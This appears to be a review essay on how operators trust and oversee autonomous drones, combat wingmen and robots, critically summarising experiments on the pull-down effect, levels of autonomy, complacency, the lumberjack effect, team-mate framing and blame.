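Joseph Lyons, who had argued that autonomous wingmen call for a different kind of trust, tested the effect on fighter pilots with his colleagues in *Is the Pull-Down Effect Overstated?*. Dolan (2024), in *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics*, reports that 13 current and retired pilots each flew six missions in an immersive cockpit simulator with four simulated uninhabited combat aircraft. The pilots had to watch the aircraft for errors, report anything unusual and choose one to strike a ground target. In four of the missions, one aircraft behaved unreliably.

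The faulty aircraft increased the pilots' workload but did not significantly reduce their trust in the others. The researchers had also given the aircraft different names and suggested that their capabilities differed, hoping this would help pilots judge them separately, but it had no detectable effect.

With only 13 pilots, the experiment could have missed a small pull-down effect, and Lyons himself said other researchers needed to repeat it. The task may also have helped the pilots blame the right aircraft, because their job was to look for errors in each one. An operator who learns only that the team missed a walker would find this harder. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that the effect seen in earlier laboratory studies applies equally to experienced operators.

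Generalising from one aircraft to the rest can be reasonable. Wood warns that a software fault, unlike a cracked camera, may affect all six aircraft. Whether the pilots' response was well calibrated therefore depends on the cause of the fault, and in the simulator the other aircraft were sound.

### Twenty points of accuracy and no clear change in trust

The experiment by Wilson and colleagues seems at first to contradict the meta-analyses. They wanted a reliable way to raise or lower operators' trust in later research, so they varied the accuracy of a target finder and expected trust to change with it. Twenty-two qualified US Army operators each spent an hour in the Army's simulator controlling the camera of a Gray Eagle, a large uncrewed aircraft.

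The operator's main task was to look for an important person in a crowded area. The target finder also sent alerts about armoured vehicles, and the operator had to check each location and report whether a vehicle was there. The finder was 90% accurate with 10% false alarms for 11 operators, and 70% accurate with 30% false alarms for the other 11. Afterwards, the two groups' scores on two standard trust questionnaires did not differ significantly.

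The study's small size is one likely reason. The researchers had planned for 34 participants and a very large effect, but the pandemic interrupted recruitment. If accuracy had the effect of 0.71 reported in the 2011 meta-analysis, an experiment with 11 people per group would detect it only about one time in three. But the researchers observed a difference of less than 0.2, so the small sample may not be the whole explanation.

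The task may also explain the result. The operators had instructions to verify every alert, so a false alarm took some of their time but did not lead them to a wrong report, and they had little need to trust the finder. The gap in accuracy was also narrower than in some earlier experiments that changed trust, one of which compared aids that were 100%, 80% and 60% reliable.

Some of the operators' other answers did differ. Those with the more accurate finder rated it as more consistent and agreed more strongly that they would believe it over their own judgment when uncertain. Wilson and colleagues also found that accuracy affected trust most among the most tired operators. All of them had come to the laboratory after a working day of 12 hours or more. But this analysis divided 22 people into six groups by accuracy and fatigue, an average of fewer than four per group. The result is too fragile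 to rely on, though it would be reasonable to test in a larger experiment.

The operators probably noticed the difference in accuracy, and it may have influenced some of their beliefs, but their overall trust did not reflect it. Experimenters who want to set trust high or low before testing the effect of autonomy cannot assume that a 20-point change in accuracy will be enough.

### Overtrust in a computer model

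Kalluri reports a much more striking gap between trust and performance, but the study had no human participants. It is an agent-based simulation, a computer program in which simulated people and robots follow fixed rules. In each scenario, five simulated people worked with five robots for the equivalent of about 33 hours. Trust was scored from 0 to 100, rising after successes and falling after failures.

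In one scenario the robots were only 40% reliable and the team completed a third of its tasks, yet average trust finished at 73. In another the robots were 90% reliable and trust finished at 38. The starting values explain much of this difference, which Kalluri presents as a separation of trust from performance. Kalluri set initial trust at 70 in the first scenario, to represent people who expected too much, and at 20 in the second, to represent people who had had bad experiences. In the three other scenarios trust started at 50 and finished between 59 and 63, so the scenarios that started with higher trust also finished with higher trust.

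Trust also rose more with the reliable robots than with the unreliable ones, as it should, by 18 points compared with only 3. It rose even when the robots failed often because, under the model's rules, other things, such as communication, also build trust. The simulation shows that overtrust can last if opinions start high and change slowly. Experiments like the one by Desai and colleagues are needed to test whether operators' opinions change that slowly.

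### Errors that need no autonomy

We can test which of these errors concern competence alone by imagining a machine that makes no choices of its own and asking whether people would still make the same errors. They would still make most of them. Someone who had never seen a better picture would find a dim one just as acceptable if it came from an aircraft under full remote control. People could stop using a metal detector that failed in its first three trials. The target finder in the Army simulator only raised alerts, and the Shadow's landing system carries out a single defined function. The pull-down effect first appeared with automated aids that had no goals to choose between.

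Trust in the evacuation robot may have depended on both its perceived competence and its apparent autonomy. Participants misjudged its competence when they relied on a poor guide to find a way out, and an exit sign pointing the wrong way might have misled them too. But they did not know that a person was steering the robot, and they may have deferred to it more readily because it seemed to be making decisions. Robinette and colleagues did not compare it with a robot that participants knew was remotely controlled, so we cannot tell from the experiment how much its apparent autonomy affected their trust.

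Operators can also be wrong about what a machine will do, even when it performs well. One of Parnell and colleagues' interviewees imagined a swarm whose standard procedure was to drop to the ground whenever a crewed aircraft approached. An operator who didn't know the procedure would be alarmed, even though every aircraft in the swarm was working perfectly. Another interviewee described an aircraft that would not bank far enough to turn because its roll angle was limited. Both problems can arise from fixed rules alone, so they resemble the automation surprises of the 1990s more than anything new.

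The meta-analyses do not separate these two kinds of error. According to Wilson and colleagues, the 2011 category of robot performance includes both reliability and predictability. The same average would therefore include operators who trust a robot more because it finds more targets and operators who trust it more because they can tell where it will go next.

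## Does more autonomy change trust, workload and oversight?

To isolate the effect of autonomy, an experimenter has to change how much a machine decides while keeping its success rate the same. Rebensky, Carmody and colleagues (2022) came close to doing this in *Teammates Instead of Tools*, using simulated aircraft on a reconnaissance mission.

### Four levels of autonomy at one level of accuracy

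Each participant supervised four uninhabited aircraft that were looking for soldiers along desert routes. Each target had to be labelled as friendly, enemy or neutral, and the participant then chose a route free of enemies for a supply convoy. The levels of autonomy differed only in how targets were labelled. At every level, the aircraft flew themselves, avoided collisions and photographed the targets they detected.

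| Level | What the aircraft did with a photograph | What the participant did |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Presented it without a label | Chose a label and confirmed it |
| Advice | Suggested a label | Chose a label, with or without taking the advice, and confirmed it |
| Consent | Filled in a label | Confirmed the label or changed it |
| Veto | Labelled it and filed it as solved | Could open the file and change the label |

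The levels were more similar than their names suggest. Even at the manual level, the aircraft found most of the targets. At the veto level, participants could not stop an aircraft from labelling a target, only correct the label afterwards.

Forty-nine people completed the experiment, and the researchers analysed results from 41 of them. Their average age was 24, and just over half had never operated a drone. After about ten minutes of instruction and a three-minute practice mission, they completed a five-minute mission at each level, in an order that varied between participants. After each mission they answered standard questionnaires about distress and mental workload, and rated their trust in the aircraft on a ten-point scale. The researchers also counted the photographs that participants took themselves, and treated these as a sign of distrust.

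The researchers scripted the aircraft's mistakes. In every mission the aircraft missed two of 26 targets, and at the three levels where they offered labels, they mislabelled two of the 24 they found. This made them about 92% accurate at both finding and labelling targets. The researchers varied which aircraft made the mistakes so that none looked consistently worse, and told participants to expect about 90% accuracy.

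This design kept the aircraft's real competence the same at every level of autonomy, except that participants had no labels to judge at the manual level. Perceived competence still varied, as some participants thought the aircraft were more accurate at the consent level than at the advice level. The wording of the messages may have contributed to this. At the advice level, participants saw a message about what an aircraft "thinks" the target is, while at the consent level the message was about how the aircraft had "marked" it.

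| Result | Manual | Advice | Consent | Veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targets correctly identified | 84.3% | 85.0% | 89.1% | 88.5% |
| Distress score | 10.1 | 10.6 | 7.4 | 8.0 |
| Workload score | 61.2 | 60.8 | 54.0 | 52.6 |
| Participants who chose an unsafe route | 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Participants identified significantly more targets, with less distress and a lower workload, at the consent and veto levels than at the manual and advice levels. Manual and advice did not differ significantly from each other on these measures, nor did consent and veto. Advice saved little effort because participants still studied each picture and chose the label themselves.

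The aircraft's own accuracy accounts for much of the higher scores. By the researchers' counts, the aircraft found and correctly labelled 22 of the 26 targets. If the score covers all 26, a participant at the veto level who never intervened would have scored 84.6%. The actual average was 88.5%, only about one target better, although each mission contained four mistakes to correct.

### Less oversight without more trust

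Participants left the most wrong labels uncorrected at the veto level. They also found the fewest of the targets that the aircraft had missed at that level, even though they had less labelling to do and more time to watch the cameras. Rebensky and colleagues suggest that participants had become complacent, but report no statistical tests of these differences. Each mission had only two wrong labels and two missed targets, so a few lapses could change the order of the levels. The numbers of unsafe routes are also too small to rank the levels reliably.

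Trust ratings did not differ significantly between the levels. Participants took the most photographs of their own at the advice and consent levels, a difference that was statistically significant when tested alone. The combined test of ratings and photographs narrowly missed significance (p = 0.06). The photographs are also an ambiguous sign of distrust, since participants at the manual level may have taken few because they were busy labelling rather than because they trusted the aircraft to find everything.

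Autonomy may still affect trust, even though the study found no significant difference. Of the eight people the researchers excluded, six had unusually high or low scores for trust or distrust. Removing extreme scores can make an average more stable, but it may also remove the people who reacted most strongly to losing control. The missions were also short, and participants faced no consequences for sending an imaginary convoy down the wrong road. An operator responsible for a real convoy might feel differently about an aircraft that labels targets without the operator's approval.

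Still, participants seem to have checked less without reporting more trust. At the consent level, they had to open every photograph to confirm its label, but at the veto level the photographs went straight to the list of solved items and nobody had to look at them. Participants could therefore have corrected fewer wrong labels at the veto level even if they trusted the aircraft equally at both levels.

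That explanation does not work for the targets the aircraft missed, because participants could find those only by watching the live video, which was the same at every level of autonomy. Complacency is a better explanation for these misses. A questionnaire might not detect this kind of complacency, because people can stop looking without deciding that the machine is trustworthy.

Some participants disliked the veto level even though it required less work from them. One wrote, "I did not like the drone making the choices for me". On a five-point scale, participants rated consent the most effective level, at 4.1, compared with 3.7 for veto. This fits their performance, since moving from consent to veto reduced the workload score by only 1.4 points and let more mistakes through.

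### When the machine stops working altogether

The aircraft in that experiment made occasional mistakes but never broke down. In 2014 Linda Onnasch and colleagues published a meta-analysis of 18 experiments, including several in which the automation failed completely and people had to take over.

The researchers ranked the versions of the machine in each experiment by degree of automation. A version ranked higher if it did more of a given job, such as making a choice instead of suggesting one. It also ranked higher if it took on later jobs, such as choosing and carrying out an action, rather than only gathering and analysing information. The researchers then compared this ranking with a ranking of the results. A correlation of +1 would mean that a measure always rose with the degree of automation, and −1 would mean that it always fell.

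| Measure | Average rank correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | +0.51 |
| Performance after it broke down | −0.34 |
| Reported workload | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | −0.29 |

More automation helped when it worked and made things worse when it stopped. The researchers called this the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree falls harder. The result for workload was weak. Six experiments linked more automation to lower workload, two linked it to higher workload and four found no difference. Research on partly self-driving cars is similarly divided, according to *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025).

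The pattern was strongest in experiments that compared a machine that only analysed information with one that also chose what to do, where the correlation with performance after a breakdown was −0.90. That figure appears to come from only two experiments, so its size is uncertain, but the distinction could matter a great deal for uninhabited aircraft. Labelling a soldier as an enemy is a way of analysing information. Rebensky and colleagues' participants chose the convoy's route themselves at every level, so even the veto level left the main decision to them. A search aircraft that decides which valley to search next is choosing what to do, and its operator may be worse prepared to take over than those participants would have been.

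*Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) compared people doing a combat task by hand, with a computer that found and identified the target while they controlled weapon release, and with full automation. They made more tracking errors by hand than with either form of automation. But they responded faster in a monitoring task when they controlled weapon release than when everything was automated, possibly because keeping a consequential decision helped them stay attentive to the rest of the work.

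The meta-analysis did not measure trust, so it cannot show whether people coped badly because they trusted the machine too much. It also doesn't isolate autonomy as well as Rebensky and colleagues did, because the more automated versions usually gave better results while they worked. People may have relaxed because of that success, regardless of what they thought about the machine's autonomy.

### Nuclear crews who did not fit the pattern

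Most of the 18 experiments in the meta-analysis used students as participants. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) tested the lumberjack effect on licensed nuclear power crews carrying out realistic procedures in a full-scope plant simulator. The crews' situation awareness rose with the degree of automation, the opposite of what the meta-analysis would predict. The expected effects on workload and on performance after a failure did not appear. They advised designers to be cautious about applying results from simple tasks to complex work.

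Wickens, Onnasch and two colleagues replied in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. Three of the four, including Onnasch, had co-written the meta-analysis. The main objection was that the experiment tested a failure of plant equipment rather than of the automation, a computer system that helped crews follow procedures for testing the plant's pressure relief system. By their account, a valve in the plant would fail to close while the computer system kept working. A better assistant might well help a crew deal with a stuck valve, but the lumberjack effect concerns what happens when the assistant itself stops or gives wrong advice.

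If an engine on a search aircraft loses power while the navigation software still works, more capable software may help the operator bring the aircraft home. But if the software fails, an operator who has left all the navigation to it may not know where the aircraft is. Findings about how operators handle a loss of engine power therefore wouldn't show how they would cope with a software failure.

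The critics also questioned the measure of situation awareness, which tested whether crews knew how important various readings were. An operator can know that altitude matters without knowing the aircraft's current altitude, which she needs in a failure. The experiment also did not measure routine performance, so it could not compare how much automation helps in normal operation with the harm it does in a failure. Wickens and colleagues added that eight crews per condition may have been too few to reveal a difference. However, the crews' ratings of how out of touch with the process each version left them did follow the lumberjack pattern.

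Given these objections, the nuclear experiment is only weak evidence that the trade-off is absent, but the older experiments are still not good evidence that it exists among experts. Wickens and colleagues accept that their meta-analysis contained few studies of professional operators in realistic settings and that the question remains open. In a separate exchange, Jamieson and Skraaning argued that complex technological systems differ in kind from simple ones because their behaviour emerges from many interacting parts and is essentially unpredictable. If they are right, adding more studies of students to the meta-analysis would not settle whether the trade-off occurs in control rooms.

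Expertise could weaken the effect. A licensed crew knows the plant well enough to notice when a procedure goes wrong, and British railway signallers who worked with automatic route setting kept monitoring it after years of use. But Bainbridge's warnings about fading skill and missing information apply to experts too. In a fair test, the same experts would use several versions of an assistant, the assistant itself would fail without warning, and researchers would measure what the experts knew at that moment and how well they recovered.

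### A narrow system that takes the controls

The automatic system that keeps fighter aircraft from hitting the ground is hard to place on a single scale of autonomy. It takes control from the pilot in an emergency, which is more authority than most uninhabited aircraft have over anyone, but it has almost no choice of action because it is designed only to avoid the ground. A search aircraft that plans an elaborate new route and waits for approval has many options but little authority.

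"More autonomy" can therefore mean more authority to act without consent, which makes a mistake harder to stop, or a wider range of possible actions, which makes the machine harder to predict. The two could affect a pilot differently. The collision system raises almost only the problem of authority, since its pilot knows exactly what it is designed to do.

A pilot can doubt a fighter's collision-avoidance system without wondering about its intentions, because it might fail to prevent a crash or take control when there is no danger. Suppose it wrongly detects danger once in 500 flights. A false warning would briefly distract the pilot, but an unnecessary pull-up could ruin an attack or send the fighter towards another in its formation. A pilot could reasonably accept that error rate in a system that only gives warnings but reject it in one that takes control.

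The more authority a machine has, the more competent it may need to be before a pilot should rely on it. But a machine with the authority to act can also help a pilot who has lost consciousness and can't respond to a warning. A pilot who weighs these risks may think that a machine that acts and one that only warns are equally accurate, and still want only one of them. Researchers who asked only how accurate each one seemed would miss this preference.

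The Air Force's concern about pilots' trust in the system counts against the idea that pilots readily accept any machine with a narrow function. It doesn't show that the system's authority to take over caused the problem, since pilots may have doubted that the system would work. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to compare pilots' trust in a version that only warns and a version that takes over, both with the same record of correct and mistaken alarms.

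### Knowing when to step in

The collision system determines when to intervene for the pilot, but the operator of an autonomous aircraft usually has to decide this herself, so she needs to know what the aircraft is about to do.

Grindley and colleagues interviewed pilots of uninhabited aircraft for a 2025 Southampton study. The pilots often spotted trouble when the aircraft did something unexpected, such as descending when it should have stayed level. Pilots can spot trouble this way only if they have a firm expectation of what the aircraft will do. When an aircraft makes its own plans, they are less sure what to expect, even if it never makes a mistake.

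Suppose two search aircraft each develop a fault that takes them off their route on one flight in 100. The first never leaves its route for any other reason, while the second also changes its route for good reasons on 19 other flights in 100.

| Aircraft | Departures from the route in 100 flights | Departures caused by a fault | Chance that a departure means a fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed route | 1 | 1 | 100% |
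| Chooses its route | 20 | 1 | 5% |

The faults are equally common, but the operator of the second aircraft has to investigate 20 departures to find one fault. After finding good reasons for a dozen in a row, she may stop investigating. Operators learn to ignore false alarms in much the same way, although here no alarm has sounded and the aircraft has worked correctly. A display that gave the reason for each departure would help her, unless the fault also corrupted the display.

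More autonomy can make oversight harder even when competence stays the same, because the operator has to judge more often whether an unexpected action has a good reason or signals a fault. Machines that aren't autonomous can pose the same problem. When an airliner changed mode under a preset rule, its pilots also had to work out whether the unexpected behaviour was a fault.

The Southampton pilots also had less information than pilots in a cockpit. They could not feel the aircraft move, and most could not hear it. Those who had worked as safety pilots close to an aircraft said that the sound had helped them notice changes and decide what to do. At a ground station, pilots got almost all their information from screens. Out-of-date readings could look the same as current ones, and some systems showed a reading without its safe limits, which the pilot had to remember. A reading could also drift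 towards danger for some time before it triggered a warning.

Even when the system gave a warning, the pilot still had to find out what had gone wrong. In four of the nine interventions the system prompted, a sensor that supplied data about the air around the aircraft had failed. Such a failure makes the readings a pilot would use to diagnose it doubtful. One pilot described asking, "What's lying to me? What's not lying to me?"

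Pilots sometimes intervened without taking over. One pilot doubted that an aircraft with bad sensor data would manage its own flight properly, so the pilot added airspeed as a safety margin and left the automation flying. Many pilots had no way to fly the aircraft by hand, so they kept relying on the automation during a fault whether they trusted it or not. Researchers who counted only complete takeovers would miss the first pilot's doubt and wrongly conclude that the others trusted the automation.

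Pilots' trust depended heavily on whether they knew the aircraft's condition. They linked this knowledge to higher trust 11 times and a lack of it to lower trust 16 times. Some pilots who had flown crewed aircraft said they did not trust an uninhabited one to look after itself when something went wrong, so they stepped in. These accounts suggest that trust can change with the information pilots have, even if the aircraft is no better or worse. The counts are approximate because two people who coded a sample of the interviews agreed only moderately. The evidence is also limited because more than half of the pilots flew the same type of aircraft.

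Constant monitoring also tired the pilots. They said their attention faded over long periods and returned quickly when something happened. One remembered being "at capacity" during an incident. The job could therefore demand too little of a pilot for hours and then too much within minutes, and an average workload score for the whole flight would hide both extremes.

### Directing a combat aircraft from another cockpit

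Those pilots could give most of their attention to one aircraft. A fighter pilot with an uncrewed wingman also has to fly their own aircraft, watch for threats and use weapons. The US Air Force calls these wingmen collaborative combat aircraft and has begun testing how a pilot might direct one from the cockpit.

In October 2025 an F-22 pilot used a tablet to command an MQ-20 drone over Nevada, according to Defense One's *The pilot of an F-22 just controlled a drone wingman in flight* (2025). The MQ-20 stood in for the drone wingmen the Air Force planned to buy. An executive at General Atomics, which makes the MQ-20, admitted that it was very hard to manage a tablet while flying a jet and operating its weapons. SlashGear's *Unmanned Fighter Plays Wingman For F-22 Raptor Pilots* describes a second test, in February 2026, in which autonomy software on the F-22 and a new pilot interface replaced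 the tablet.

Early in October 2026, an F-22 pilot directed a YFQ-44A, an aircraft that Anduril designed for the programme. D'Urso (2026), in *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time*, quotes the Air Force as saying that the pilot issued "high-level tactical directives" to a single aircraft. The drone's software turned these into manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks. Libertad Digital's *El futuro del combate aéreo pasa una prueba fundamental* (2026) adds that the two aircraft took off from the same California base and met in the air, and that the pilot sent the drone an updated mission plan by datalink. The demonstration lasted several hours.

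The F-22 test flight showed that a pilot could send a general instruction from a fighter and that the FQ-44 drone could carry it out, but it is not evidence that pilots trust such an aircraft. The accounts of the test give no ratings of the pilot's trust or workload, and do not report how often the pilot checked on the drone. A pilot following a test plan also relies on the drone because the plan requires it, whether or not the pilot trusts it. Stassis (2026) reports in *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight* that the Air Force intends to use the data for software integration, further testing and new ideas about how to use the aircraft. A flight can serve these purposes without measuring the pilot's trust.

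Comparing the flights would not show the effect of autonomy either, since the drone, the software and the pilot's controls all changed between October 2025 and October 2026. The simulator experiment that tested the pull-down effect on fighter pilots is better evidence, because the researchers deliberately made an aircraft unreliable and measured the pilots' trust. Workload changed without a clear change in trust, as in Rebensky and colleagues' experiment, but both experiments were small.

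The Air Force is also worried about workload. On 1 December 2026, Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey, the military deputy in its main acquisition office, told a conference that operators in general already faced a "massive cognitive load". He warned that with uninhabited aircraft, "we risk drowning people in the data once we get it all connected". Trevithick (2026), in *Pilots 'Risk Drowning In Data' When Controlling Future CCA Drones*, reports the remarks and notes that it remains unclear how many drones one pilot will direct. Suggestions range from three to eight drones for each crewed fighter.

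Cropsey gave a senior official's judgement without presenting measurements. His warning was mainly about how much data many connected sensors would send to the person making lethal decisions. A fleet of simple, remotely piloted aircraft could overload a pilot in the same way. Autonomy partly solves that problem, because a drone that flies itself needs fewer instructions.

The number of drones still matters because each one needs some attention. Suppose each drone needs the pilot to approve one decision a minute, and each approval takes ten seconds. Three drones would take up half of the pilot's time. Eight would require 80 seconds of approvals every minute, which is impossible even if the pilot does nothing else. The Air Force could let the drones act without approval and give the pilot a veto, but Rebensky and colleagues' results suggest that more mistakes would then get through. Switching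 from approval to a veto reduced their participants' workload only a little, but those participants sat at a desk with no other tasks. A pilot in combat might benefit much more, but might also have less time to look for mistakes.

Cropsey wants the pilot's decisions to be simple, and he compared the ideal system to a phone, which is complicated inside but easy to use. This simplicity could conflict with the pilot's need to know when to step in. The Southampton pilots lost trust when they could not tell what an aircraft was doing, and an interface that hid too much could leave a fighter pilot in the same position with eight aircraft at once. Designers might do better to leave out routine readings and show each change of plan with its reason. They could test this in a simulator, where Cropsey wants the trials and errors to happen and an experimenter can make a drone fail without endangering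 the pilot.

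## Do operators treat machines as team-mates, and with what effect?

People arguing over the word "team-mate" often treat three separate questions as one: what operators call a machine, whether they act towards it as they would towards a colleague, and whether doing so improves their judgement of it. For example, one operator might call a search aircraft "she", thank it after every flight and still read its route log line by line, while another might insist that it is only equipment and never open the log.

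### What people call the machine

In a survey that Lyons and colleagues describe, about a third of workers called the intelligent technology they used a team-mate, so the idea isn't confined to researchers. We can't tell from this answer whether these workers checked their technology any less than the others did.

The later experiment, in which people read descriptions of machines, linked team focus, interdependence and communication to commitment to the technology. It has a similar limit, because the participants had no machine to check or override. The results are therefore evidence about attitudes but not about reliance.

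In one simulated reconnaissance task, 44 people worked in pairs alongside a synthetic pilot, and researchers counted how often they personified the pilot when talking and how often they spoke of it as an object. Speaking of it as an object was correlated with lower ratings of trust and human-likeness, but personifying it was not correlated with either rating. Neither way of talking was related to how well the crew performed.

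The researchers concluded that people personify machines mainly because it makes communication easier. If they are right, an operator who calls her aircraft "she" reveals very little about how much she trusts it. Her supervisor might learn more if she started calling it "that thing" instead.

### Crews with a hidden human pilot

McNeese, Demir and colleagues, in *Understanding the Role of Trust in Human-Autonomy Teaming* (2019), studied trust in 22 crews. In each crew, one student planned the route, another took the photographs, and a trained experimenter in another room flew the aircraft. All three communicated by text. The experimenter typed with a restricted vocabulary, and the students believed the pilot was software.

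Each crew flew ten missions in two long sessions, a week or two apart. The researchers made displays fail and had the pilot sometimes misunderstand a message or fail to anticipate what the crew needed. In the last mission, a simulated cyber-attack sent the aircraft into enemy territory while the pilot denied this. Only 41% of the crews dealt with the attack successfully.

After each session, participants answered questions about the pilot and about each other, on a scale where 5 meant strong agreement.

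| Statement (shortened) | About the synthetic pilot | About the human crew member |
|---|---|---|
| I wish I had a good way to keep an eye on them | 4.18 | 3.30 |
| I would give them a critical task I could not monitor | 2.67 | 3.63 |
| I would let them have complete control over my task | 2.30 | 2.91 |
| If someone questioned their motives, I would give them the benefit of the doubt | 3.21 | 3.76 |

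People had worked with both partners for hours and clearly regarded them differently. But the pilot had a limited vocabulary and a list of planned failures, so they may have had good reason to distrust it. Their answers don't show that they distrusted it because they thought it was a machine.

The paper's best-known findings are that poorly performing crews trusted the pilot less and that trust fell over time. The evidence for the first finding is weak. Only one of the 25 questions showed a significant difference in trust in the pilot, and that difference was between the low-performing and middling crews, with the best crews scoring in between. McNeese and colleagues also leave open whether low trust caused poor performance or resulted from it.

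Average trust in the pilot fell from 4.09 after the first session to 3.54 after the second, though the overall change between sessions was just short of statistical significance (p = 0.051). Participants completed the second questionnaire after the mission with the cyber-attack. Anyone who had just watched the pilot fly towards the enemy and deny it had reason to trust it less, so the decline may partly reflect good calibration.

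The best crews also said at the end that talking to the pilot felt less like talking to a real person, and that they enjoyed working with it less. They evidently did not need to think of it as a person to do well.

*Trust and Team Performance in Human–Autonomy Teaming* (McNeese, Demir and colleagues, 2021) reported the same differences between crews and the same loss of trust, again with a simulated agent. The two papers appear to describe one experiment, so the second should not count as independent confirmation.

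Earlier crews in the same simulator had flown with real software as their pilot. McNeese and colleagues report that these crews performed as well as all-human ones but communicated and coordinated less well. Part of the problem seems to have been that they volunteered less information. Lyons and colleagues point out that teams generally perform better when their members pass on information before anyone asks for it.

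A crew can manage without this habit while everything goes to plan, because each member knows what to ask for. It matters more when something unexpected happens. For example, a photographer who doesn't know that the aircraft has a new height restriction will not think to ask about it.

### What people infer about a machine's aims

The synthetic pilot and the human crew members behaved differently, so it is hard to know how people reacted to the pilot's being artificial. In *Robot Capability and Intention in Trust-based Decisions across Tasks* (2019), Xie, Bodala and colleagues avoided this problem by using the same program as both the robot and the supposed human. They recruited 400 people online to play a game with a simulated uninhabited aircraft, and told half that a robot would decide where the aircraft went and half that another player would.

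In each round of the search task, the aircraft could go to one of two places, which differed in weather and number of targets. Participants could accept its choice or give up some points to choose the place themselves. High scorers had a chance of an extra $10, which gave participants a reason to choose carefully.

The program had four versions, combining high or low capability with high or low risk-taking. In rain, the high-capability versions succeeded 83% of the time and the low-capability versions never succeeded. The high-risk versions tried for more targets even where failure was likely.

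After five rounds, people in the robot group could tell capability and risk-taking apart. On average, they rated the capable versions 52 out of 100 for capability and the others 29. They rated the risk-taking versions 66 for risk and the cautious ones 42. They also used the two judgements separately when the task changed. Mapping needed the same skill as searching but involved no choice between risks, while fire-fighting needed a new skill but did involve such a choice. People's estimates of capability changed less for mapping, and their estimates of risk-taking changed less for fire-fighting. The differences were only a few points, but both were in the predicted direction.

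Both judgements also affected whether people let the aircraft decide. People who liked risk were more willing to delegate to a robot they saw as a risk-taker, while cautious people were less willing. Someone could therefore think the robot highly capable and still take over because it would take a risk they would not. A model that included capability and intention as well as overall trust predicted these decisions better than overall trust alone.

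This experiment is good evidence that people judge an autonomous machine's priorities as well as its skill, but much weaker evidence that they need to think it benevolent. "Intention" here meant a preference for risk, which the researchers set with a single number. A person could learn that preference by watching a few rounds, without wondering whether the robot meant them well.

The experiment also shows how a machine's choices can mislead people about its competence. The less capable, cautious program tended to choose safer searches, so it succeeded more often than its skill would suggest. In the group that believed another player was choosing, more than half of those paired with this program described it as highly capable, and only a quarter identified it correctly. In the robot group, about a third made the same mistake. A search aircraft that picks its own valleys could build up a similarly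 misleading record, and its operator would find out only when she sent it somewhere difficult.

The label alone led people to report more trust in the supposed human than in the robot, and to think its decisions were more like their own. But they did not delegate to it significantly more often.

### Whether teamwork improves the work

*Defining human-AI teaming the human-centered way*, a review of research on AI in the workplace, cites research by James Walliser and colleagues to suggest that employees accept an AI more readily and feel better about working with it when they see it as a team-mate. Greater acceptance is useful if the machine works well, but it could also lead people to accept a poor one.

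Walliser and colleagues published two experiments on teamwork in 2019. In one, regarding a partner as a team-mate rather than a tool improved people's feelings and behaviour but not their performance. In the other, setting goals and clarifying roles with the partner before starting improved all three.

The second result doesn't necessarily depend on companionship. A search operator who decides beforehand which valleys the aircraft will cover, and what it should do if the light fails, has a clearer plan whether she thinks of the aircraft as a colleague or as equipment. McNeese and colleagues also say that in a related experiment, which Walliser's group published in 2017, a person secretly simulated the machine. Such experiments show how people might work with a very capable machine, but they may make cooperation look easier than it would be with real software.

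### Faces, stars and blame

A machine's appearance could harm an operator's judgement if it changed how much she relied on the machine while its performance stayed the same. Gall and Stanton (2024), in *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming*, tested this possibility with 31 people playing a simple air traffic control game. Participants guided aircraft past a danger zone while a software partner recommended routes. Before and after each game, the partner appeared as either a human face or a machine, with one, two or three stars. Participants had two stars, so the partner was nominally their junior, equal or superior.

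All six partners had the same error rates, so a well-calibrated participant would have relied on them equally. Instead, the odds that participants accepted a recommendation were about a third lower when the partner looked like a machine, and about 50% higher for a one-star partner than for a three-star one.

The result for rank is doubtful, because the stars seem not to have worked as intended. When Gall and Stanton asked whether each partner was more of a leader or a follower, participants gave almost the same answer whatever its rank. The analysis also appears to treat more than 8,000 decisions by only 31 people as independent, which can make a small difference look more certain than it is. Accepting a recommendation is also a crude measure of trust. Participants rejected, ignored or overrode about four in five recommendations, and may sometimes have done so because they were too busy to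 respond.

After each game, participants also rated how much the partner was to blame. In hard games, they blamed a human-faced partner with three stars nearly one point more, on a seven-point scale, than one with a single star. Some wrote that they had expected more of the senior partner. People often treat a human boss the same way, but the doubt about the stars applies here too.

Gall and Stanton describe other experiments with a similar pattern. People took more responsibility for a failure when the robot was their subordinate or equal, and assigned more to the robot when it was their supervisor. Another experiment used a story about a drone strike that might prevent a terrorist attack but endanger a child. People blamed a human pilot far more for cancelling the strike than for launching it, but blamed an artificial decision-maker about equally for either choice. Many were unsure whether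 blaming a machine made sense. About 72% felt comfortable judging an AI agent morally, but 51% felt comfortable judging an autonomous drone.

In a 2006 experiment by Kim and Hinds, people gave a robot more of the credit and blame, and took less themselves, when it had more autonomy. This fits the worry of Shneiderman and other critics that operators will feel less responsible for machines that seem to act on their own. But people who blame the robot aren't simply confused, because if it made the decision that went wrong, that decision was part of the cause.

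A robot can cause a result without being accountable for it. An operator may reasonably say that the aircraft chose to leave the valley, even though she was responsible for checking that someone searched it. The blame experiments can't show whether an operator who says this would have checked less beforehand, because participants reported whom they blamed only after the task or story was over.

### What people bring to a security robot

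Operators also differ from each other before they meet a machine. *Trust in the Danger Zone* (Lin, Panganiban and colleagues, 2022) measured how much these differences affected confidence in a robot's judgement. In the study, 118 psychology students played a soldier checking a route ahead of a motorcade. They travelled through a simulated town and stopped at 24 scenes. At each one, a text message told them whether a robot had judged the place safe or threatening.

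The robot existed only as these messages. Half the students read physical reasons for its verdicts, such as traces of chemicals or the shape of a weapon in an X-ray image, and the other half read psychological reasons, such as signs of fear or aggression in people's breathing, faces or speech. The scenes and verdicts were the same for both groups.

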